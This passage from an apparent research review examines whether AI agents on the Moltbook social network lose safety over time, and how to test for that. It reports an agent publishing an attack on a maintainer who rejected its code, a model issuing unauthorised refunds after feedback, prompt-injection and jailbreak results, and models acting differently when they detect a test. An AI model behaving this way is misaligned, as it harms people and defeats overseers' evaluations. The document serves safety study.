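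All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came first. The table gives the share of requests that each model handled safely at four of the eight depths tested.

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
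| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

The "9–52%" improvement in the abstract is in percentage points. Six of the seven models gained more from the first five tasks than from the next fifteen, so safety improves mostly early in a session.

Sun and colleagues then altered the session history to see which part mattered. With Llama 70B, they kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's answers with short agreeable text, and safety still rose from 25% to 86%. When they kept the answers and replaced the requests with random text, safety rose only from 24% to 26%. They conclude that the requests account for most of the increase, perhaps because a run of normal tasks makes the model behave more like a working agent.

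That holds on average but not for every model. With Qwen3.5 9B, a history of random text raised safety from 53% to 77%, more than real tasks did. Some of the safety gains from fake answers may also come from models getting worse at using tools. After Llama 8B's own answers were replaced with agreeable text, its score on an ordinary test of tool use fell from 78% to 50%, and an agent that stops using its tools can't do much harm with them. Real tasks left the models' ordinary abilities about the same, so this objection doesn't affect the main result.

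The study covers only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A bigger reason to doubt that Moltbook also "warms up" an agent is that the earlier tasks in the study were harmless. Sun and colleagues contrast their result with previous work in which a hostile conversation weakened a model's refusals, either by escalating gradually or by including examples of harmful compliance. A Moltbook feed is somewhere in between, with many dull posts and some that try to manipulate the reader. The danger on Moltbook also comes from text the agent fetches rather than from its user's request. Priyanshu and colleagues varied session length on their frozen platform, but they don't report the results in a way that would settle whether a long visit makes an agent safer or less safe.

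The finding could complicate the precaution of running every Moltbook visit in a fresh session. This keeps strangers' posts out of the owner's private chat, but the agent then starts each visit without having completed any tasks in that session, the condition in which these models were weakest. Nobody seems to have tested whether that makes an agent more likely to obey a malicious post.

An agent's context can't hold months of experience. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, an OpenClaw session typically continues until a reset, which may come daily or after a period of inactivity, and the software condenses older turns into a summary when space runs short. A change that keeps growing for longer than a session lasts has to be stored outside the context.

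### Lessons from harmless tasks

Saved experience had the opposite effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agents in this study turn each finished task into a short lesson, store it, and retrieve the three most relevant lessons for each new task, while the model's weights stay fixed. They collected lessons only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator, and then received harmful requests.

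When the agents used a fixed set of lessons, attack success (the share of harmful requests they carried out) rose for all seven models on all three tests. It also rose when the agents kept adding lessons as they worked. The next table shows results from that second version on harmful tasks in a web browser. The last column shows results when the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount.

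| Model | Before | With saved lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Extra text alone changed little in the control, so the content of the lessons caused most of the rise. Retrieving more lessons at once made GPT-4o even less safe. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most of the lessons described how to get something done and none explained when to stop. A note on lighting a stove, for instance, is harmless in itself but becomes harmful if someone asks the agent to start a fire.

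In some cases the lesson had only taught the agent the right output format, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. These cases made up 39% of Claude's newly unsafe cases on household tasks, but a much smaller share of most models' newly unsafe cases on browser tasks. The agents had become more dangerous because they were more capable, but they weren't necessarily more willing to cause harm.

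Most of the increase in attack success came in the first steps. The rate then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues report a further decline in safety in longer runs of around 800 steps. This is some of the best evidence that accumulation can make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it.

It also seems to contradict the cold-start study. Both teams used the Agent-SafetyBench test. A history of real tasks made Sun and colleagues' models 3 to 16 points safer, while saved lessons made Zhao and colleagues' models 2 to 7 points less safe on the web-related part. The most likely explanation is that a full session includes a series of ordinary requests, which seem to help, while a saved lesson records only how to complete them. The teams also used different models and judges, so this is a guess.

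The content of an agent's memory therefore matters more than its size. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store refusals of harmful requests as well, attack success rose far less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Feedback stored in memory can also make agents less safe. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models prepared records of past actions and the ratings these had earned. In customer service cases, GPT-5.2 went from never acting unsafely to always doing so, taking shortcuts such as unauthorised refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of unsafe actions stayed at zero in all four kinds of work, although the study had only 40 cases in total. Upvotes could have the same effect on Moltbook if agents recorded what earned them, but the Maryland study described earlier found no sign that agents wrote more of what had scored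 well.

### Agents that rewrite their persona

The best-known case of a possible persona change began in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. According to Shambaugh's record of the account's activity, the post came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which suggests that software was running the account.

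The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. The operator also said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on.

Its persona file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and kept the default text inviting the agent to evolve the file. The operator didn't know when those two lines had appeared or changed. If the agent added them because of what it read on Moltbook, this would be a lasting change with a real victim. But the file also called the agent a "scientific programming God" and misspelled "amendment", which looks like a person's work. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack,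 and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He doesn't split the 75% by whether the operator wrote the file or the agent had edited it, and suspects a mixture.

Dated copies of the file would have settled much of this. Without them, there is no evidence that Moltbook changed the agent, and the operator also switched between several companies' models, any of which might have behaved differently. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites the case as documented personality drift and gives it as the reason its own agents were not allowed to edit their persona files. The precaution was sensible, but Shambaugh offers drift only as one possibility.

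Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for 48 hours and let them edit their own SOUL.md files. They tested four models and three starting versions of the file, from unconditionally trusting to highly cautious. MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote its file the most, while less capable models read posts without changing theirs. Agents that started with the cautious version mostly left it unchanged, so an owner's initial wording may affect how easily the file changes later.

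The researchers then gave all four models one edited file from a MiniMax agent with the middle version. They tested each model on 30 prompt injections before and after the swap. The number of successful injections fell from 1 to 0 for MiniMax, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B and from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues think the agent had picked up warnings from the site, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety.

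A persona file can change on Moltbook within two days, and the change can be for the better. But this result comes from a single file, which three of the four models received from another agent. It doesn't show what those three would have written for themselves, or what a file would look like after months of editing.

A persona's wording affects how an agent handles posts. In the MissClaw experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the same model five personas and showed each one false posts from a moderator, with comments that all agreed with them. The posts misled the "bold" persona 61% of the time and the "skeptical" one 17% of the time. An agent that edited the scepticism out of its own persona could therefore become much easier to mislead, even if it read no more posts than before.

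### Twenty rounds of self-training

Changes to the weights would be the hardest to undo, and Wang and colleagues' theorem is about these changes. To support the theorem, they ran two small systems for 20 rounds, both built on the open model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner agent wrote questions, a solver agent trained on them by reinforcement learning, and the questioner then trained on the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries to memory, but their weights did not change.

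After each round, the researchers tested the models on 50 harmful requests from a standard set, using GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters chosen to stop a model from refusing. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the answers were separately scored for harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). They also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

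In the system trained by reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded more often over the rounds, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and truthfulness fell. The system that used only memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents kept summarising one another's mistakes.

The starting score of 3.6 is already high on a scale where 1 is harmless. The attack was already succeeding before any self-training, so the experiment mostly shows a weak defence getting weaker. It is little evidence of whether a model that reliably refuses ordinary harmful requests would stop doing so.

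The paper also describes no control group, so the cause is uncertain. Wang and colleagues blame isolation from human feedback, but they didn't train the same model for 20 rounds on questions written by people, and its safety might have fallen just as much if they had. Qi and colleagues, whose harmfulness scale they used, found that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Training a single model on its own questions would also have shown whether having several agents made any difference.

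The memory result does not support the theorem either, because the weights in that system never changed. It fits better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that saved experience can do harm by itself.

### Training a model on Moltbook posts

*The Moltbook Files* includes the missing kind of control. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and, separately, on an equal number of Reddit posts. They did both at three strengths, with each step up using more passes through the data and more adjustable parameters. They measured TruthfulQA accuracy, which is the share of questions for which a model picked the one true answer. For alignment, DeepSeek-3.2 scored the models' answers to questions designed to reveal broadly harmful attitudes, with 100 as the best score.

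| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 93 ± 4 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 91 ± 4 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80 ± 15 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 93 ± 7 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 93 ± 4 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75 ± 17 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 87 ± 3 |

Heavy training on Moltbook posts halved the model's truthfulness score, but training on Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much. At the heaviest setting, the Moltbook-trained model scored 2.7 points lower than the Reddit-trained one, a gap that could easily be chance with 817 questions. Training on casual forum posts seems to hurt truthfulness whether people or agents wrote them.

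The paper's results don't support its claim of a "consistent decline" in alignment after training on Moltbook. The score dropped at the medium setting, but with a very wide margin of error, and it was back at its original level after the heaviest training. Training on Reddit produced the lowest score.

These tests also leave out much of what an owner would worry about, such as whether the trained models would write malware or reveal a secret. Before training, the researchers removed spam from the posts and masked personal details and credentials. A developer who trained on the raw posts could get a worse result, and the paper recommends screening such data for leaked credentials.

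### What reaches an ordinary Moltbook agent

Only the effect of context is unavoidable, because every visit puts posts in front of the model.

Whether agents remember what they read on Moltbook depends more on their owners than talk of agents "learning" there suggests. In the MissClaw experiments, agents saved none of the false posts unless the user asked them to save something, although *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents as updating their own files as they go. A casual request to jot down anything interesting led agents to save the false claim in 27% of runs, and the 91% reported earlier came from an explicit instruction to review the session and update MEMORY.md. Some configurations also trigger a save automatically before the software condenses a long session, so an agent might store a stranger's claim without its owner asking it to save anything.

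Even then, memory files are optional and typically don't hold an agent's full browsing history, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). The systematic record of lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied requires software designed to keep it, or an agent that writes itself similar notes. Moltbook also gives agents less to learn from than a job would, because, as Zerhoudi and colleagues observe, they have no functional reason to take part.

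By default, an agent can also edit its persona file without any extra step by the owner. Whether it does appears to depend on the model and the file's original wording. The owner can prevent such edits by making the file read-only.

Only a developer can change a model's weights, so this is the least likely way for a particular agent to change while it is on Moltbook. But if a company trained a new model on Moltbook posts, any effect would also reach agents that use that model and have never visited the site.

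## How to test for degradation, and what a finding of none establishes

One experiment could test most of these routes at once, because an agent's context, memory and persona file are all text that researchers can copy. Published studies have tried only parts of this experiment. If done well, it could estimate how much safety agents lose on a network. If it detected no loss, researchers could still estimate how large a loss it might have missed.

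### Four groups of identical agents

The researchers would make several hundred copies of one agent, all with the same model, persona file, notes and invented secrets about an owner. They would randomly assign each copy to one of four groups for four weeks.

| Group | What its agents do |
|---|---|
| Live network | Read and write posts, and get replies from other agents |
| Frozen platform | Read and write posts on a stored copy of the network, where nobody answers |
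| Ordinary work | Do non-social tasks with the same number of steps |
| No activity | Nothing between tests |

Random assignment avoids the problem that weakened the Chirper.ai studies, where quarrelsome agents may have sought out quarrelsome threads. Comparing the live and frozen groups shows the effect of getting replies. Comparing the frozen and working groups shows the effect of reading and writing posts, and comparing the working and idle groups shows the effect of being used at all. The frozen group needs a fresh copy of the network every day so that it reads posts as recent as those the live group reads.

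It is easy to leave out the control group that works alone, but a test needs one because agents can change without interacting with each other. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary tasks alone made models safer. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) included a similar control in their study of personality, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave copies of one Qwen model private briefs on how to spend a budget. Some copies then discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, some reasoned about it alone with the same number of model calls, and some did neither. All of them answered ten personality questions before and after, and the researchers added up how far each agent's scores on five traits had moved.

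| Between the two questionnaires | Movement, first scenario | Movement, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Brief and solitary reasoning | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No brief, no activity | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Solitary reasoning produced about three quarters of the increase over the brief alone, although the paper's title credits social interaction. The remaining gap between discussion and solitary reasoning could easily be due to chance. In the last row, even agents that did nothing appeared to change, because a model often answers the same question differently the second time. The difference between discussion and the brief alone remained when the researchers removed this randomness. A personality questionnaire doesn't measure safety, but a safety study without a control group of agents working alone could similarly attribute the effects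 of a long session to other agents.

### Testing agents without changing them

Every agent would take safety tests before the four weeks, weekly during them and again afterwards. The tests would cover each kind of safety behaviour separately and look like ordinary messages and tasks. The testers should run each test on a temporary copy of the agent and then delete the copy. Otherwise the tests would build up in the agent's memory, and the agent might learn to pass them.

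After the last week, the testers would test each agent in three states: with its final files, with its memory cleared, and with every file restored to its original version. If clearing the memory brings the unsafe rate back down, the change was in the memory. If the rate falls only when every file is restored, the change was probably in the persona file. A fully restored agent should behave as it did at the start, apart from chance variation. If it doesn't, the provider has probably changed the model, or something has gone wrong with the tests.

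The researchers also need to log what each agent read. Failure-First's posts on Moltbook had almost no visible effect, but hardly any agents seem to have seen them.

Testing an agent once in each of 300 situations gives much stronger evidence than testing it ten times in each of 30, though both are 300 trials. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small set of prompts caused most failures, while 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced none in three attempts. Suppose an agent always fails in 5% of situations and never in the rest. A random sample of 30 situations would include none of the dangerous ones 21% of the time, and repeating the trials wouldn't change that. A random sample of 300 would almost always include at least one.

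Some repetition is still useful because refusals vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer led to a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts.

A model judge can label thousands of results, but people have to check its labels on a sample with plenty of unsafe cases, and the judge shouldn't be told which group an agent was in. Errors that are the same before and after a change cancel out only partly, although Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that they cancel out. If a judge misses 30% of all violations both times, a real rise from 2% to 3% will look like a rise from 1.4% to 2.1%. The errors may also differ between groups, for example if agents on the network pick up slang that the judge misreads. In Kaplan's study, the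 judge's labels matched the reviewers' on 96% of clear replies, but one of the two reviewers was an AI assistant and the human labelled only 20 replies.

Kaplan's study is more convincing on calibration. Kaplan first tested the same unchanged models twice to see how much the results varied by chance, then trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers to see how large a change had to be for the tests to detect it. Researchers studying a network could similarly add a harmful rule to an agent's notes and check whether their tests detect it. If the tests miss the rule, finding no degradation after a month on the network is only weak evidence that the agent is still as safe as before.

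The calibration also shows how much a small test can miss. The smallest change that one set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in one model and 8 to 11 points in another. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so that set might easily miss a ten-point fall in refusals.

### What zero violations can rule out

Suppose an agent commits no violations in 300 independent trials. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

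(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, so the clean result is still consistent with a rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent that met 20 risky occasions a day would do something unsafe once every five days on average.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that safety tests provide useful evidence but not proof of safety. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean trials are strong evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, favouring it by about 14 to 1. But they favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, so a result that is reassuring about a common harm can be nearly useless for a rare one.

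Testers learn more from each trial when the test separates safe agents from unsafe ones more sharply. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. However, testers have to know those success rates, so they have to try the campaign on an agent they already know is unsafe. They also have to count the campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones.

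The same formula applies to whole networks. If one network runs for 15 days without collapsing, as the all-Claude town in *Emergence World* did, the upper bound on the daily risk of collapse is

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%,

or 20% by the quick approximation. Even this weak bound assumes that the risk is the same every day. Without that assumption, one surviving network shows only that the chance of collapse within 15 days is below 95%. If 20 independent networks all survived, the figure would fall to 14%, but they still wouldn't show what happens on day 16.

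### How many trials it takes to see a small change

Comparing two groups takes many more trials than putting a bound on one rate. Suppose agents act unsafely on 2% of risky occasions after ordinary work and on 3% after a month on the network. The number of trials each group needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 2% and 3%, each group needs about 3,800 trials. With 300 trials per group, the researchers would expect six violations in one and nine in the other, a gap that often arises by chance.

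The formula treats all trials as independent, but trials on the same agent aren't. An agent that has saved a bad rule may fail many of its tests for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of trials per agent and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same agent. With 20 trials per agent and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 3,800 trials become about 11,000, which means about 550 agents in each group.

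Adding more trials per agent soon stops helping. If trials of the same agent have a correlation of 0.1, they can never give more information than ten independent trials. The 13 agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* together made about 5,200 visits to Moltbook in a week. At that correlation, running one safety trial per visit would have given only about as much information as 130 independent trials.

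Agents on the same network also affect one another and face the same scam waves and rule changes. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) argues that in such cases the analysis should group participants by the exposure they share, even if the researchers randomised at a different level. All the agents in the live group share one network, Moltbook.

Even a tiny correlation between agents on the same network can matter a great deal. Suppose 500 agents on one network each give one result, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.02. Their results provide about as much information as those of 46 independent agents. Spreading the same 500 agents evenly over ten separate networks would raise that number to about 250. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 within their groups of eight, so the problem could be negligible or serious. Researchers who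 run only one live network can't tell how much of any difference they find is due to that network's particular history.

The model experiment therefore needs several live networks. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated Reddit-like forum that researchers ran 30 times with different random seeds. Nobody can rerun Moltbook, so researchers would have to build private networks or send new batches of agents to the site months apart. Private networks are easier to repeat, but their populations may differ greatly from Moltbook's.

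### Showing that a change is small

When a comparison finds no significant difference, the network may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains a better approach, called equivalence testing. Before collecting data, the researchers set a margin, which is the largest difference they would treat as no difference. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and they can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If they are worried only about agents getting worse, the interval needs only to exclude a loss larger than the margin.

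In the invented example below, the margin is 1 percentage point. The unsafe rate is always 2.0% after ordinary work and 2.4% after time on the network, and all trials are independent.

| Trials per group | Unsafe actions, work and network | Difference in points, with 90% interval | Significant? | Loss above 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 and 12 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | No | No |
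| 5,000 | 100 and 120 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 400 and 480 | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Yes |

Both of the smaller experiments would count as "no effect" if significance were the only test, but the one with 500 trials can't exclude a near doubling of the unsafe rate. The largest experiment shows that the network has a real effect, but one small enough to accept under the chosen margin.

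*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows both outcomes in real data. The researchers tested how safety scores changed when models worked inside different kinds of agent software. They chose a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference they thought could affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual tests fell within that margin. For one kind of software, ReAct, the overall change was statistically significant and also within the margin.

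Researchers need to justify the margin they choose. A margin of two percentage points may be acceptable for a behaviour that goes wrong 10% of the time, but for one that goes wrong once in 1,000 occasions, a twentyfold increase would count as no change. They also have to fix the margin in advance, since otherwise they could pick one that their data happened to satisfy.

### What more trials cannot fix

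A larger experiment gives a more precise answer about the conditions it covers, but some changes may begin only after it ends. An agent's notes might stay harmless until the software starts condensing them, or a network might slowly approach the critical mass needed to change a convention. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for example, ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns and found more unsafe behaviour with the higher limit, especially failures in which errors built up over several steps. Some of the increase may have occurred because the extra turns gave agents more chances to fail.

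Kaplan used one set of questions to test whether a model would decline chances to gain more resources or power than its task needed. For a Qwen model that reasoned before answering, the results hardly changed until 90% of its training examples were harmful. Anyone who extrapolated from the results up to 75% would have predicted no problem.

A null result, meaning a test that detects no difference, may hold only under the conditions tested. After training on 75% harmful examples, the same model scored within 3 points of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched its reasoning off, it scored 30 points worse. More trials with reasoning on would not have revealed this, so an owner who turns reasoning down to save money can't rely on a test run with it on.

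An experiment can also fail to measure the kind of harm that occurs. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what agents say from the violations they attempt and the effects they cause, and argues that checking only the text misses some failures. For example, an agent could write harmless posts while sending its owner's files to a stranger.

Tests can also miss changes if they are too easy or too hard. If every agent refuses a crude request for malware, the test can't show that some have become easier to persuade with a cleverer one. An agent that already obeys every prompt injection can't get worse on a test of prompt injection, however much it changes in other ways. The best tests are ones that agents fail some of the time at the start, so the failure rate can rise or fall.

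Each result is also limited to the models and populations tested. If an owner switches an agent to a newer model, the earlier result no longer covers it, even if the newer model is safer on average. A result from a network of harmless agents may not hold after scammers join. In *Workerville*, the same agents behaved very differently depending on whether their colleagues encouraged caution or shortcuts.

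### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies beat its predecessors. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported that awareness also grew with model size across 15 open models.

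A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open models distinguished tests from real conversations internally, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of this in the text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests, then suppressed every mention of testing that they could detect. The models still wrote different code in tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and not always put into words.

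Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines evaluations as evidence. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer or less safe than it is. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous mentions of testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when a prompt said safety researchers would review the answer, Claude Opus 4.7 became 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. A model may also misbehave in a simulation because it concludes that nothing real is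 at stake.

The greatest danger in a test of degradation is that the agents' awareness of being tested changes during the experiment. If agents always behave 5 points better in tests than outside them, the before and after results are both wrong, but the difference between them can still be right. An agent that has spent a month reading about jailbreaks and safety tests may recognise more tests than it did at the start. It could then score as well as before while behaving worse outside the tests.

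Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding tests in the agent's normal work and checking how test-like they look. Kaplan had two model judges rate how test-like each question looked, and found no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others. But the questions averaged 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would have behaved if the questions had seemed real.

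### What a bounded null result can refute

A precise null result can still refute some claims. Suppose someone claims that taking part in a network doubles an agent's unsafe rate within two weeks. If the rate starts at 2% and an experiment shows with 95% confidence that two weeks on the network raised it by less than 1 percentage point, the claim is very probably wrong for that agent and that kind of network. The same kind of result can refute a claim that every agent inevitably degrades, if it specifies how soon and by how much. A claim without a time scale, like the closed-loop theorem, can't be refuted this way, but it also gives an owner no reason to expect degradation this year.

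Kaplan reports one such null result, from a test that placed 100 exchanges about medical questions in the context of an unmodified Qwen model, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's scores on the self-interest questions differed by no more than 2.5 points between the version where all the answers were harmful and the version where they were correct. This is evidence against the idea that a context full of bad conduct quickly corrupts any model. However, the test covered only one small model with reasoning on, and with the harmful examples the model mentioned being in a test on 75% of the questions, so it may have answered more carefully than it otherwise would.

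A bounded null result also supports a deployment of the same length and kind. If the test lasted two weeks, the owner has direct evidence that any loss of safety will probably be small when the same agent runs for two weeks with the same tools on a similar network, but not when it runs for a year. For a year-long deployment, the owner could restore the agent's original files every two weeks, making it a series of short deployments. This wouldn't protect against changes in the network itself.

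### Checking findings of harm

Findings that agents got worse need the same scrutiny. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one method and 1 in 72 with another. The first rate is six times the second, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one. The researchers treat the result as a reason for further study and do not claim that the first method is less safe.

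Testing many outcomes makes chance findings likely. If a study tests for changes in 20 kinds of unsafe behaviour at the 5% level, it will find one significant change on average even if nothing has changed. Researchers should therefore name their main outcome in advance and correct the other results for the number of tests.

A single failure can also be weak evidence of a high rate. In Kaur's example of 520 trials, one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% would have produced about five failures. One failure shows that the agent is capable of the harmful act, but not that the network made the act more likely. If the act is catastrophic, knowing that the agent is capable of it may be enough for an owner.

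To show that social networks make agents less safe, unsafe behaviour has to increase more in the live group than in the working group, and on more than one network. The result then holds only for the period tested. Unsafe behaviour that rises for two weeks may level off in the third, as the conformity theory would predict, so it is as speculative to assume that a rise will continue for a year as it is to assume that a flat trend will.
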